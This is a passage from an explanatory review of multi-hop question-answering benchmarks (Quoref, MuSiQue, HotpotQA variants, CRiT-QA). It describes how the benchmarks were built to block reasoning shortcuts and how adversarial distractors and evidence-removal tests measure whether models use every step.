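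Wu and colleagues therefore added the rule that the two expressions must be in different sentences, with the more informative one first, such as a name before a pronoun. They also chose paragraphs with many names and pronouns, so that each answer would have several candidates. A computer science student wrote 200 new questions for Quoref's paragraphs under these rules. The model trained on single sentences answered 35.4% of the new questions, and the best models of the time scored 13 to 18 points lower on them than on the original questions.

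The rule about different sentences, together with more rival names, removed some of the shortcuts without a live model. But a model that had never needed to connect sentences in training could still answer more than a third of the questions, and the questions came from a single writer who may have been unusually careful. Quoref remains in use as one of four datasets in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), which includes only benchmarks that its researchers considered not yet fully solved.

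### Checks in guidelines from 2025 and 2026

Some newer datasets with verbatim answers focus on question wording. For *HeQ* (2025), a set of Hebrew span questions first published in 2023, the researchers vetted candidate writers partly by how many words their questions shared with the answers. They then graded accepted questions as "verified", "good" or "gold", reserving "gold" for questions that required inference. The gold grade could help users select harder questions, but the inference may involve only one sentence.

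*MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) used a language model to write over 1.2 million questions in 306 languages and then rephrase them to make word matching less useful. Human raters judged whether the questions sounded natural in 30 of the languages. Rephrasing removes the shared words that led models to many HotpotQA answers, but it doesn't add a second plausible answer. The ratings don't measure how much of the text is needed to answer a question.

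Other projects have people or models answer the questions before accepting them. For *MultiLoKo* (2025), a set of short-answer questions in 31 languages, workers from a separate company reviewed each question, and two more people then answered it. The researchers dropped the question if either person disagreed with the original answer or found the question ambiguous. *MDBench* (2025), which has questions about several machine-written documents, instructs checkers to read everything and solve the problem before comparing answers. These procedures can confirm that the full text leads to one answer, but they don't test whether part of the text would be enough, because the checkers have all of it or, for *MultiLoKo*, may already know the answer.

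*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of questions about collections of PDF documents, vetted 20 annotators by giving GPT-5 the pages that each had marked as evidence. If GPT-5 can answer from those pages, they are probably sufficient together. MultiRC's checkers instead test whether each piece of evidence is insufficient alone. A benchmark would need both checks to show that its marked evidence is sufficient and no more than necessary. The annotation guidelines for the PDF dataset set a loose target of about 20% multi-hop questions, and 17.3% of the final questions need more than one page.

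A filter that uses several live models depends less on the behavior of any single one. *MultiNRC* (2025) had native speakers write reasoning questions with short answers, and kept only those that at least three of five leading models got wrong. These questions are hard for current models, but the difficulty could come from missing cultural knowledge or difficult logic as easily as from the need to combine facts. MuSiQue used models specifically to filter out questions with steps that a reader could skip.

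*Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of four-step questions, has a guideline that directly addresses answer types. Ten students corrected the single-step questions that make up each item and scored their wrong options. Options that are nearly impossible to tell apart without the full reasoning get a 5, and options from unrelated categories get a 1 or 2. In a span-based benchmark, the checkers would have to look for plausible wrong answers in the passage. Adding the sentence about the keeper from Esk would raise the Tolm question's score.

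## Can questions be assembled so that no step can be skipped?

For MultiRC and Quoref, people wrote complete questions, which checkers or a live model then tested for shortcuts. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) instead built *MuSiQue* from simple questions in existing datasets. They used models to test whether one question depends on the answer to another, and had people write a combined question only after its parts had passed. The benchmark has 24,814 questions of two to four hops, and each answer is a span from a context of 20 paragraphs.

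### Two questions about novelists

Assembling questions so that no step can be skipped is meant to exclude questions like one in HotpotQA, which asks for the satirical novel that made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. The reader is supposed to find out that Kurt Vonnegut wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect* and then look up his best-known novel. But the context mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a reader who skips the first step will still give the right title.

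Trivedi and colleagues contrast this with a question they would accept. It also asks what novel an author is best known for, but its context contains three possible answers, and the reader can't choose among them without knowing which author the question is about.

Both questions have two steps and seem to need both. When the author's name in the second step is hidden, only one answer still fits in the first context, but three fit in the second. The Tolm question fails in the same way as the Vonnegut question until the passage mentions that Jonas Hale grew up in Esk.

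### When skipping steps pays

Suppose a question has $k$ steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If it works through all of them, it reaches the right answer with probability at most $p^k$. The model could instead skip to the last step and try to answer it without the earlier answers. This works with some probability $r$, which is at most $p$ but does not depend on the number of earlier steps.

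Take $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.7$. With two steps, honest work succeeds with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and beats the jump. With four steps it succeeds with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ and loses. The crossover comes between three and four steps:

$$p^k > r \iff k < \frac{\ln r}{\ln p} = \frac{\ln 0.7}{\ln 0.9} \approx 3.4$$

So adding steps to a question makes the shortcut more attractive unless the builder also lowers $r$. If the last step has three equally plausible answers, a model that jumps to it is right a third of the time, and with $p = 0.9$ honest work then wins for questions of up to ten steps. (Skipping only the first few steps is never the best shortcut in this calculation, since every step the model still performs costs it another factor of $p$.)

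Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, but scores on MuSiQue roughly follow the argument. One of the models that Trivedi and colleagues tested splits a question into steps and answers them one at a time. Its F1 was 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. If we treat 57.9 as $p^2$, we get $p \approx 0.76$ and would expect about 44 and 34 for the longer questions. Another model, which reads the question and all the paragraphs at once, scored near 42 regardless of the number of hops, and beat the step-by-step model by about 14 points on four-hop questions. A model that skips steps would produce similarly steady scores, but the scores alone don't prove that this one did.

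Scores can also fall on questions with more hops because the search fails to find useful passages. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) tests a seven-billion-parameter system that has to find its own passages. It answered 40% of two-hop, 22% of three-hop and 10% of four-hop MuSiQue questions exactly right. In a sample of 100 of its errors, 48 happened because the search returned an unhelpful passage, and only 12 were errors of multi-hop reasoning.

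Some current models are still more accurate when they work step by step. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen3.5 models answer the steps of MuSiQue questions in order, putting each answer into the next step. On two-hop questions, the smallest model got 45% right this way and the largest got 65%. At every size, this was more accurate than asking for the final answer directly.

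### The MuSiQue condition

To turn the argument into a test, Trivedi and colleagues represent each question as a graph. Every step $q_i$ has an answer $a_i$, and an arrow runs from $q_j$ to $q_i$ if $q_i$ mentions the earlier answer $a_j$. Let $M$ be a strong trained model, $C$ the context, and $q_i^{m_j}$ the step $q_i$ with $a_j$ hidden. The MuSiQue condition has two parts:

$$M(q_i^{m_j};\, C) \neq a_i \quad \text{for every arrow } (q_j, q_i)$$

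$$M(q_i;\, \varnothing) \neq a_i \quad \text{for every step } q_i$$

The first part requires the model to fail on a step when it has the whole context but not the earlier answer. The second requires it to fail on every step when it has the step's complete wording but no context, which excludes questions the model can answer from memory.

Testing every dependency between steps matters because a gap in any one of them lets a model skip a step. In the question about the home county of the lighthouse's designer, a model could skip the first step and still answer correctly, even though the last step had no such gap.

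The condition also depends on $M$. A question that satisfies it for one model can violate it for a stronger one.

### Stages 1 and 2: finding questions that fit together

The builders began with single-hop questions from five datasets based on English Wikipedia, including SQuAD. Errors accumulate when questions are combined. If 5% of the single questions were faulty, about 19% of four-hop questions would contain at least one fault. So in the first stage they removed every question that none of five trained models could answer even partly, which probably also removed some sound but difficult ones. They also dropped questions whose answer was missing from the paragraph, and paragraphs shorter than 20 words or longer than 300.

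In the second stage, a program looked for pairs of questions in which the answer to one was a named entity that appeared in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so that question can be paired with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" The two questions had to come from different paragraphs, and a pair qualified only if three automatic checks all indicated that both mentions of the name referred to the same person or thing.

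This way of pairing connects MuSiQue's steps through names, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how models handle sentences linked by a cause or a comparison.

### Stage 3: hiding the earlier answer

The third stage applies the condition. The builders hid the earlier answer in the second question of each pair, so the models received a question such as "Who succeeded ___?" along with the paragraph containing the answer, mixed with nine distractors that a search had found using the same incomplete question. The models were copies of Longformer, a language model for long texts, and none was tested on a question it had trained on. A question passed if the average answer F1 of two models was at most 25, or at most 75 if the models did not both identify exactly the right paragraph.

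Only 26.5% of the second questions passed. For the rest, models could often find the answer without the name the question was about. Single-hop questions tend to include a lot of identifying detail, which helps explain why so many two-paragraph questions in HotpotQA have a shortcut.

The first question in each pair had an easier test. The models received it without any text, and it passed if their average F1 was below 50. Of these first questions, 74.5% passed. The builders skipped this test for second questions for simplicity, so the filter is weaker than the condition.

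MuSiQue later repeated the filter on its finished validation set, using models trained on the dataset, and 87.7% of the first questions and 79.0% of the second questions passed. Those rates are far higher than in the original pool, but about a fifth of the second questions still failed the filter meant to exclude them, even with models from 2021.

Trivedi and colleagues also built a version of the benchmark without the filter to measure the filter's effect. The single-paragraph model in this table picks one paragraph and answers using only that paragraph.

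| Version of MuSiQue | Single-paragraph F1 | F1 with all paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Without the filter | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| With a random split into training and test questions | 85.1 | 87.3 |

The model that read all the paragraphs scored only 1.4 points higher than the model that read one when the questions were unfiltered, but 10.3 points higher when they were filtered. So the filter did more than make the questions hard. The comparison is rough, though, because the two models differ in design and because a language model wrote the combined questions for the unfiltered version, while people wrote the ones in the released benchmark.

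### Stages 4 and 5: longer chains and a careful split

The fourth stage joins the surviving pairs into questions of two, three or four hops. Some are simple chains, such as "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", which leads from Giles to Belfast, then to Northern Ireland, and then to the pound sterling. Others branch. In one, the reader must work out separately that McDonaldization is named after McDonald's and that Horndean is in England, then look up when the first McDonald's opened in England. The builders used each bridging entity in at most 25 questions and each single-hop question in at most 100.

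Even with these limits, the same parts recur often. The finished benchmark has 24,814 questions but only 4,132 different final answers, or one for every six questions, and only 7,676 supporting paragraphs. If the builders had divided the questions at random, a model could have seen most of the test answers during training. The last row of the table shows that the single-paragraph model scored 85.1 with a random split. A model that received the paragraphs but no question scored 69.5, compared with 3.4 on the released version. This model could only have learned which answers tend to go with which paragraphs.

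The fifth stage therefore separates the training questions from the validation and test questions. Two questions count as overlapping if they share a single-hop question, the answer to any step, or a supporting paragraph. The builders chose a training set with as little overlap as possible and deleted the questions that still overlapped with it. They then separated the validation and test sets similarly. Any benchmark built from reusable parts needs a step like this, and the table suggests that careless splitting could undo everything the filter achieved.

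### Stage 6: distractors from the same pool

HotpotQA's distractors came from a search on the complete question. For the bonobo question, that search returned nature reserves and no other animals. MuSiQue's distractors came from a search on all the single-hop questions joined together, without the intermediate answers. The query for the Tolm question would contain both "Who designed the Harrow Lighthouse?" and "Where did ___ grow up?" This makes the search more likely to return paragraphs about other people's childhoods, which a model could confuse with the paragraph that has the answer.

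The builders drew distractors only from paragraphs that support some single-hop question in their pool. A distractor for one question can be a supporting paragraph for another, so a model can't recognize the supporting paragraphs by their style. A model that wasn't shown the question identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, but scored zero when they came from the pool.

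| Paragraphs in the context | Source of distractors | Single-paragraph F1 | F1 with all paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wikipedia | 42.5 | 57.2 |
| 10 | Question pool | 28.0 | 54.1 |
| 20 | Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| 20 (as released) | Question pool | 32.0 | 42.3 |

Trivedi and colleagues conclude that using 20 paragraphs instead of 10 makes the benchmark both harder and less open to shortcuts. The table supports the claim about difficulty better than the claim about shortcuts. With distractors from the pool, going from 10 to 20 paragraphs lowered the score of the model that reads everything by 12 points but raised the single-paragraph score by 4, so the advantage of reading several paragraphs shrank from 26 points to 10. Much of the extra difficulty may come from having more text to search rather than from having to connect facts.

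### Stages 7 and 8: people, and unanswerable twins

People are first involved at the seventh stage. The builders tried out 100 crowdworkers and kept 17. These workers saw the single-hop questions with their paragraphs, checked whether the linked names referred to the same thing, and wrote one question that used every step. They rejected about 8% of the links. Writing the questions cost about $11,000.

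In the eighth stage, the builders paired every question with an unanswerable version. They kept the question's wording, picked one of its steps at random, and built a new context in which no paragraph contains the answer to that step. As in the earlier sufficiency test on HotpotQA, a model has to judge whether each context is sufficient, and it scores zero on the pair if it gets either one wrong. Removing the evidence is safer here because the builders knew the answer to every step and could leave out every paragraph that contained it, including ones that no annotator had marked.

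With the twins, the single-paragraph model's F1 on the test set fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8. Guessing sufficiency at random would get both twins right a quarter of the time, which would have left the single-paragraph model with about 9 points, so it must have judged both twins the same way almost every time. This is partly due to its design. A model that answers from one selected paragraph can't count the relevant paragraphs, and counting them is how the single-paragraph XLNet did well on the earlier test.

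Nobody measured how well people do on the pairs, but one of the researchers judged 50 single contexts and agreed with the label on 45. If mistakes are independent, that 90% agreement implies that a person would judge both contexts in a pair correctly only about 81% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues have since used the pairs outside reading comprehension, including MuSiQue in their test of whether language models decline to answer when they should.

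### How much less open to shortcuts is it?

For a fair comparison, Trivedi and colleagues cut the training sets of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions are built from templates, to 20,000 questions each, about the size of MuSiQue's. They also had the same seven crowdworkers answer 125 questions from each benchmark. The DiRe score in the table estimates how well a model can do without connecting the supporting paragraphs.

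| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Single-paragraph model | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Question without paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Paragraphs without question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |

Every shortcut score is much lower for MuSiQue, but ordinary scores were lower too. With complete contexts, the model used for the DiRe scores reached 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. On both datasets, its DiRe score is about 80% of its score with complete contexts. So a model that scored 47 on MuSiQue in 2021 had shown little more ability to connect facts than one that scored 80 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

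People outscored the single-paragraph model by 46 points on MuSiQue, compared with 20 on HotpotQA and 23 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Because of this larger gap, a near-human score on MuSiQue would have been hard to explain by the shortcuts known at the time.

Some of MuSiQue's difficulty might be specific to the kind of model used to filter its questions, a danger Phang and colleagues described. Trivedi and colleagues tested for this with an older recurrent network, a different kind of model from those in the filter. It scored only 13.6, so the filter had not just kept questions that are easy for other designs. A newer language model, T5, scored about 6 points higher than Longformer in the same role.

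### Awkward questions and faulty labels

Composed questions can sound like puzzles. One is about when "the people who captured Malakoff" came to the region where Philipsburg is located. The people are the French and the region is the Caribbean, but hardly anyone who wanted to know when the French came to the Caribbean would phrase the question this way. A benchmark of such questions measures whether a model can follow a chain of descriptions, but it may be a weaker test of how well the model answers questions people really have.

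The human score of 78.0 suggests problems beyond style. The crowdworkers usually found the supporting paragraphs (F1 of 93.9), and they agreed with each other (84.1) more than with the reference answers. Faulty reference answers would produce this pattern, although the 84.1 and 78.0 aren't strictly comparable, because each person had two colleagues' answers to match when agreement was scored.

Audits from 2026 found such faults. Tao and colleagues sampled 80 MuSiQue questions and examined those that at most two of nine language models had answered correctly. They found that seven of the 80 were defective. One asks which county borders Bancroft's county, though several do. Another asks what team an African footballer of the year plays for, and the answer key accepts only the national team, while the models named the club. A third asks for a child of Mahmoud Mirza's father, and all nine models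 reasonably answered "Mahmoud Mirza", which was marked wrong. A four-hop question asks how certain people were "expelled from the natural boundary between Thailand and Vat Yotkeo's country", which the auditors found impossible to interpret. The defect rate in the sample is about 9%, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 17%. The audit would also have missed faulty questions for which most models happened to give the answer in the key.

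Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026) used a word-matching program in *ConRAG* to check the links between steps. In 312 of the 2,066 MuSiQue validation questions that form a simple chain (15%), at least one link involved a name missing from the marked paragraphs. The same was true of 95 of 6,785 questions (1.4%) in 2WikiMultiHopQA. Word matching overstates the problem because a paragraph may use another form of a name. In 163 of the 312 MuSiQue questions, the missing name was the starting point of the chain. A language model had to identify the starting name for some questions, and it was correct in 92 of 100 checked cases.

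A marked paragraph can also contain the right names without stating the needed fact. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to judge whether the passages a search had found were enough to answer each step. At about 9% of steps, the search had found the marked paragraph, but the model judged that the answer wasn't there. The model was somewhat too strict, since when it disagreed with human annotators in a sample of 200, the annotators usually thought the step was answerable.

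### MuSiQue scores in 2026

On 790 MuSiQue questions with the full context, Tao and colleagues measured accuracies of 87.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 88.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 86.1% for Qwen 3.7 Max. Two earlier models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, got 62.6% and 79.3% on smaller subsets. Accuracy isn't the same measure as F1, but the 28-point F1 gap that Trivedi and colleagues found between people and their best model has closed. Faulty questions seem to account for many of the remaining errors. After Tao and colleagues removed the seven defective questions from their sample of 80, the three current models averaged 94.9% on the other 73.

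Scores still vary a lot between studies. In *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 got 66 of 150 MuSiQue questions wrong although it had all the supporting paragraphs. That study's scoring compares words and allows little deviation from the reference answer, which is harsh when reference answers can be full sentences like "Sales began worldwide in April 2012". The model and the sample also differ between studies, so it's unclear how much of the gap the scoring explains.

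The part of the condition about answering without any text has held up worst. In 2021, a model trained to answer from the question alone scored 4.6. In *Hi-Q*, Kim, Park and Han (2026) gave 1,000 MuSiQue questions to GPT-4o mini without any paragraphs, and it reached an F1 of 21.7. GPT-5 reached 37.6, more than the 2021 single-paragraph model, which had the text. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the steps of a question for a search, it often filled in intermediate names that the search had not returned.

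Hiding the earlier answer in the text no longer works for a model like that, which may be able to name the successor to the first President of Namibia without either paragraph. Better distractors would not change this. When Tao and colleagues removed a supporting paragraph from MuSiQue questions that the three current models had answered correctly, the models failed only 27.4% of the time, probably in part because of such prior knowledge. Running the filter again with a 2026 model would remove many of the questions that can be answered this way, but the next model would be able to answer more of the remaining ones from prior knowledge.

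## Do misleading passages force a model to use every sentence?

Better distractors can stop a model from guessing an answer from the text, but not from recalling one it already knows. If two passages fit the last step of a question equally well, the model can tell which is right only by using the earlier step. MuSiQue finds such passages by searching existing paragraphs, while other researchers have written their own.

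In the lighthouse passage, the added sentence that the first keeper, Jonas Hale, grew up in Esk was such a rival. It removed the shortcut to Tolm but left a weaker clue. Hale is not described as a designer, so a model could choose the person who is, without checking which lighthouse that person designed. Adding "Hale designed the Corran Lighthouse" removes this clue too, because each town then has a complete chain leading to it from a lighthouse.

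Research on HotpotQA took the same course, with isolated rivals in 2019 and complete rival chains in 2024.

### Fake documents for HotpotQA

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, sampled 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA and found that 26 had a shortcut based on matching words. One asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics organization, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. A reader can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", by matching the words "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", without finding out who the father is.

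To close such shortcuts, they wrote a program called AddDoc that makes altered copies of the paragraph containing the answer. In one example, the question is about the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai. The program works as follows:

1. It replaces "Mumbai" with "Delhi", a word that tends to appear in similar contexts. If it can't find a suitable word, it borrows the answer to another question.
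2. The copy now contradicts the original, because Tata has two headquarters. The program therefore replaces the company's name with the title of a random article, which produces an Indian technology company called "Valencia Street Circuit Limited".
3. A model could learn to ignore paragraphs whose title appears nowhere else, so the program also adds a real paragraph that mentions the Valencia Street Circuit.
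4. Each new paragraph takes the place of one of the original distractors, which keeps the number of paragraphs the same.

AddDoc doesn't consult any model, so unlike the adversarial distractors of Min and colleagues, its fakes aren't aimed at one model's weaknesses.

Jiang and Bansal tested a recurrent network much like HotpotQA's original baseline and their own two-step version, which they also trained to find the bridge entity. They trained each model with and without the task of marking supporting facts. The scores below are for exact match, with four fake paragraphs for each paragraph that contains the answer.

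| Model | Usual training, original test | Usual training, test with fakes | Trained with fakes, original test | Trained with fakes, test with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Baseline, marking facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step, marking facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

The baseline lost almost 16 points. Comparison questions, about 21% of the test, had no misleading passages added, so the loss on the other questions must have been closer to $15.65/0.79 \approx 20$ points.

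Training with fake paragraphs restored 11 of the 16 points the baseline had lost, and everything lost by the two models that marked supporting facts. The models may have learned to connect paragraphs, but the recovery doesn't prove it, because single-paragraph BERT, which can't connect them, also recovered most of its loss after retraining on adversarial distractors. A model could also learn to spot quirks in the fakes. For example, the altered Tata paragraph places Delhi in the state of Maharashtra, and Ho and colleagues list AddDoc among the methods that produce unnatural text.

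Adding misleading passages cannot fix some questions. One asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and the paragraph about *The Babadook* states both that it was Kent's debut and who produced it. Jiang and Bansal advise question writers not to make the last step too specific, and give the question about the government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer as a good example. But vague wording helps only if the context contains another plausible answer. Min and colleagues found a shortcut in that same question because its context had no other actress with a government position.

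### A complete but wrong chain

The fake passages from 2019 did not lower the scores of later language models. When Bhuiya and colleagues tested 2,000 AddDoc examples in 2024, F1 went from 50.3 to 51.7 for Llama-2-13B and from 53.9 to 54.6 for Llama-2-70B, and stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral-8x7B. They thought the passages failed because no name linked them to the rest of the reasoning. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Augmentation Training*, had already used the reasoning chain to decide which distracting sentences to insert. Bhuiya and colleagues went further and wrote a complete second chain.

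The fake paragraphs are based on HotpotQA questions that people had already split into two steps. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. A program changes one detail in a step, here "home" to "playoff", and GPT-4 writes a paragraph for each step of the altered question. The first fake paragraph says that the team held its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the second says that this arena has 4,500 seats. The real paragraphs give the home arena as the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which has 3,677. The model still receives the original question, so it has to use the word "home" to pick the right arena.

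All the models scored much lower with the fakes. (Longformer had trained on HotpotQA, while the others saw only a few examples in the prompt.)

| Model | Original F1 | F1 with fakes | Drop with linked fakes | Drop with unlinked fakes | Drop with last-step fakes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15.2 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21.1 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
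| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 23.8 | 25.2 | 16.1 |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 23.7 |

Linked fakes form one complete wrong chain. Unlinked fakes cover both steps but come from different chains, so the first step doesn't lead to the second. In the last column, all the fakes are alternatives only to the paragraph that contains the answer.

Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that complete wrong chains are harder for language models than unlinked fakes. That holds for three of the four models in the table, but GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with unlinked fakes. For Mixtral and Llama-2-70B, unlinked fakes caused a drop about four fifths as large as the drop from complete chains. The comparison is also rough because the conditions used different questions, as their differing original scores show.

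The number of fake paragraphs mattered more. With four instead of two, the drop grew from 20.6 to 35.4 points for GPT-3.5 and from 12.1 to 21.4 for Llama-2-70B. GPT-4, tested on 250 questions with linked fakes, lost 7.2 points with two and 14.1 with four, even though it had written the fakes. Whether the altered detail was a name made little difference for most models. Running a Llama model several times and taking its most common answer reduced the drop by only two or three points.

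### Invented names and traps at every hop

A model may already know the answers to HotpotQA questions, so when it answers correctly despite a misleading passage, we can't tell whether it found the answer in the text or remembered it.

In 2025, Serbanescu, Alavi and colleagues released FalseCoTQA, which pairs multi-hop questions with false chains of reasoning that they call "knowledge-grounded". Tao and colleagues tested three 2026 models on 300 of its MuSiQue-based questions. The models averaged 63.8%, compared with 87.4% on 790 ordinary MuSiQue questions. The two sets contain different questions, so the false chains may not account for the whole difference.

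Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, tried to stop models from answering from memory by changing the facts as well. In their example, a model given no text correctly named Mike Medavoy as a founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF*. They had a language model replace the answer to every step of a MuSiQue question with an invented name and rewrite the supporting paragraphs to match, leaving the question unchanged. If the Tolm question were about a real lighthouse, the passage would now name an invented designer and an invented childhood home.

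A question with $N$ hops then gets $N$ trap chains, each diverging from the correct chain at a different hop. For the Tolm question, one trap might diverge at the first hop, with the statements that Jonas Hale repaired the lighthouse and that he studied in Esk. The other would diverge at the second hop, with the statement that Brandt retired to some other town. Every false answer is of the same type as the correct one, so a model can't identify the correct answer just by looking for a town.

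Yun and colleagues added the changes one at a time for two models. The scores are for exact match.

| Text the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original supporting paragraphs | 34.96 | 59.08 |
| Supporting paragraphs with invented names | 24.77 | 50.86 |
| Invented names and traps | 19.30 | 47.74 |
| Question only | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros in the last row show that neither model could produce the invented answers from memory. Unlike on HotpotQA or MuSiQue, a correct answer on CRiT-QA therefore has to come from the text.

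The wrong answers are harder to interpret. About two thirds of Qwen's total loss, and almost three quarters of Gemini's, came from the invented names, before any misleading passages were added. A question about *UHF* still names a real film, so the text now contradicts what the model has learned about it. A model that gives the real answer anyway may have connected the facts correctly but relied on what it had learned instead of the text. Yun and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers were the real-world ones, which would help to separate this from a failure to connect the facts. *CofCA*, a benchmark from 2025, found a similar effect of altered facts. GPT-4 matched 69.9% of answers exactly on Wikipedia-based benchmarks and 53.1% on altered text, but *CofCA* also has new questions, which may be harder.

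The traps themselves lowered Gemini's score by only 3.1 points in this experiment. In the main comparison of ten models, Yun and colleagues report a score of 44.27 for Gemini on what appears to be the same test, which would make the drop 6.6 points. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the traps lowered the score less than the invented names did. Other models from 2024 and 2025 scored lower in the main comparison, with 40.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 39.59 for GPT-4o.

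Even with the traps, a model may still be able to answer from one sentence. Yun and colleagues had the language model change the relations in the trap chains as well as the names. If it changes the relation in the last hop, Hale "studied in" Esk, but Brandt is still the only person who "grew up" anywhere. A model could then find Tolm from the sentence about Brandt alone. To prevent this, a trap has to differ from the correct chain at an early hop and match its wording at the last hop, as the strictest competing paths in Tao and colleagues' REALHOP benchmark do.

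### What else could lower the score?

Suppose a model relies on a last-step shortcut for a share $s$ of the questions it gets right. A trap adds one equally good rival, so the model picks the right answer half the time on those questions and loses $s/2$. If the new text also confuses it on a share $d$ of the other questions, the total drop is roughly

$$\text{drop} = \frac{s}{2} + d$$

A drop of 12 points could mean that the model used the shortcut on 24% of the questions and was never confused, or that it never used the shortcut and was confused on 12%, and the score alone doesn't show which.

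Confusion of this kind is common. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues gave nine language models factual questions about Iran with true but misleading hints, and accuracy fell by 25% on average. A well-chosen irrelevant fact can mislead a model even when the model isn't skipping a reasoning step.

Longer texts can also be harder. Both HotpotQA studies controlled for this by replacing distractors instead of adding to them. Bhuiya and colleagues also compared lengths, and their fake paragraphs averaged 81 words, against 96 for the originals. CRiT-QA has no such control. A trap that leaves the chain at the first hop needs a new paragraph for every hop, one that leaves at the second hop needs one fewer, and so on, for a total of up to

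$$N + (N-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

That makes as many as three extra paragraphs for a two-hop question and ten for a four-hop question. GPT-4o's F1 on CRiT-QA fell from 52.8 on two-hop questions to 36.5 on four-hop questions, but chain length, the number of traps and the amount of text all increased together. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) describes how to keep length constant by padding every context with irrelevant text to a fixed total. Padding CRiT-QA's trap-free version this way would show how much of the traps' effect is due to length.

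A fake passage can also accidentally make a question unanswerable. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of their altered examples and found no fake passage that contradicted the correct answer, though with a sample this small the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Bhuiya and colleagues inspected 232 examples and discarded 13. They also had five people answer 49 questions, and concluded that the fake passages were not a problem for humans. The evidence for this is weak. The participants averaged only 70.6% correct (84.6% when their votes were pooled), even though they saw only the relevant sentences and chose from four or five options. Nobody answered the same questions without the fake passages, so the study can't show whether the passages made the questions harder. Yun and colleagues report no human scores, and they acknowledge that their machine-written text may contain quirks a model could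 exploit.

Jiang and Bansal found that when fake documents turned the baseline's correct answer into a wrong one, the new answer overlapped with a fake document in 96.3% of cases. So the model was picking up the planted text rather than failing at random. The figure is somewhat inflated because some of these answers spanned several documents.

Even an answer taken from a misleading passage doesn't prove that the model skipped a step. In the hockey question, a model that goes from the team to the Maple Leaf Arena and then to its 4,500 seats has combined two paragraphs. Its answer is wrong because it overlooked the word "home". A model that ignored the team and looked for any arena's seating capacity could give the same answer. Bhuiya and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether language models are "attentive readers", and their test measures attention to detail at least as much as it measures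 whether a model connects facts.

### Resisting a trap

Current models seem to have little trouble with the misleading passages that Bhuiya and colleagues wrote in 2024. The three models that Tao and colleagues tested averaged 87.8% on 300 of Bhuiya and colleagues' questions, compared with 81.2% on a different sample of ordinary HotpotQA questions.

This doesn't show that they used every step. When Tao and colleagues removed one needed piece of evidence from questions with these fakes, the models still answered correctly about half the time. One likely reason is that GPT-4 was instructed to invent the names in the fake chains, while the correct answers are real. A model that already associates the Androscoggin Bank Colisée with the team can choose it over the arena in the fake chain without using the sentence about home games. CRiT-QA avoids this problem because its right and wrong answers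 are both invented, but a model may still be able to reject a trap by the wording of its last hop.

A distractor blocks a shortcut only if it offers a convincing wrong answer to a model using that shortcut. Tao and colleagues therefore argue that lower accuracy with stronger distractors doesn't show that a model's correct answers depend on every hop.

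## Do current language models still answer when needed evidence is removed?

Tao and colleagues tested whether correct answers depend on every hop. They gave three language models from 2026 each question with its full context, then again once for each needed piece of evidence, with only that piece removed. On three standard multi-hop benchmarks, the models still answered correctly after most removals.

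### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

Tao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of necessity. A piece of evidence is conceptually necessary if the remaining text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. It is behaviorally necessary for a model if the model answers correctly with the full context but not when that piece is removed. Evidence can be conceptually necessary without being behaviorally necessary, because a model may already know the missing fact or guess correctly.

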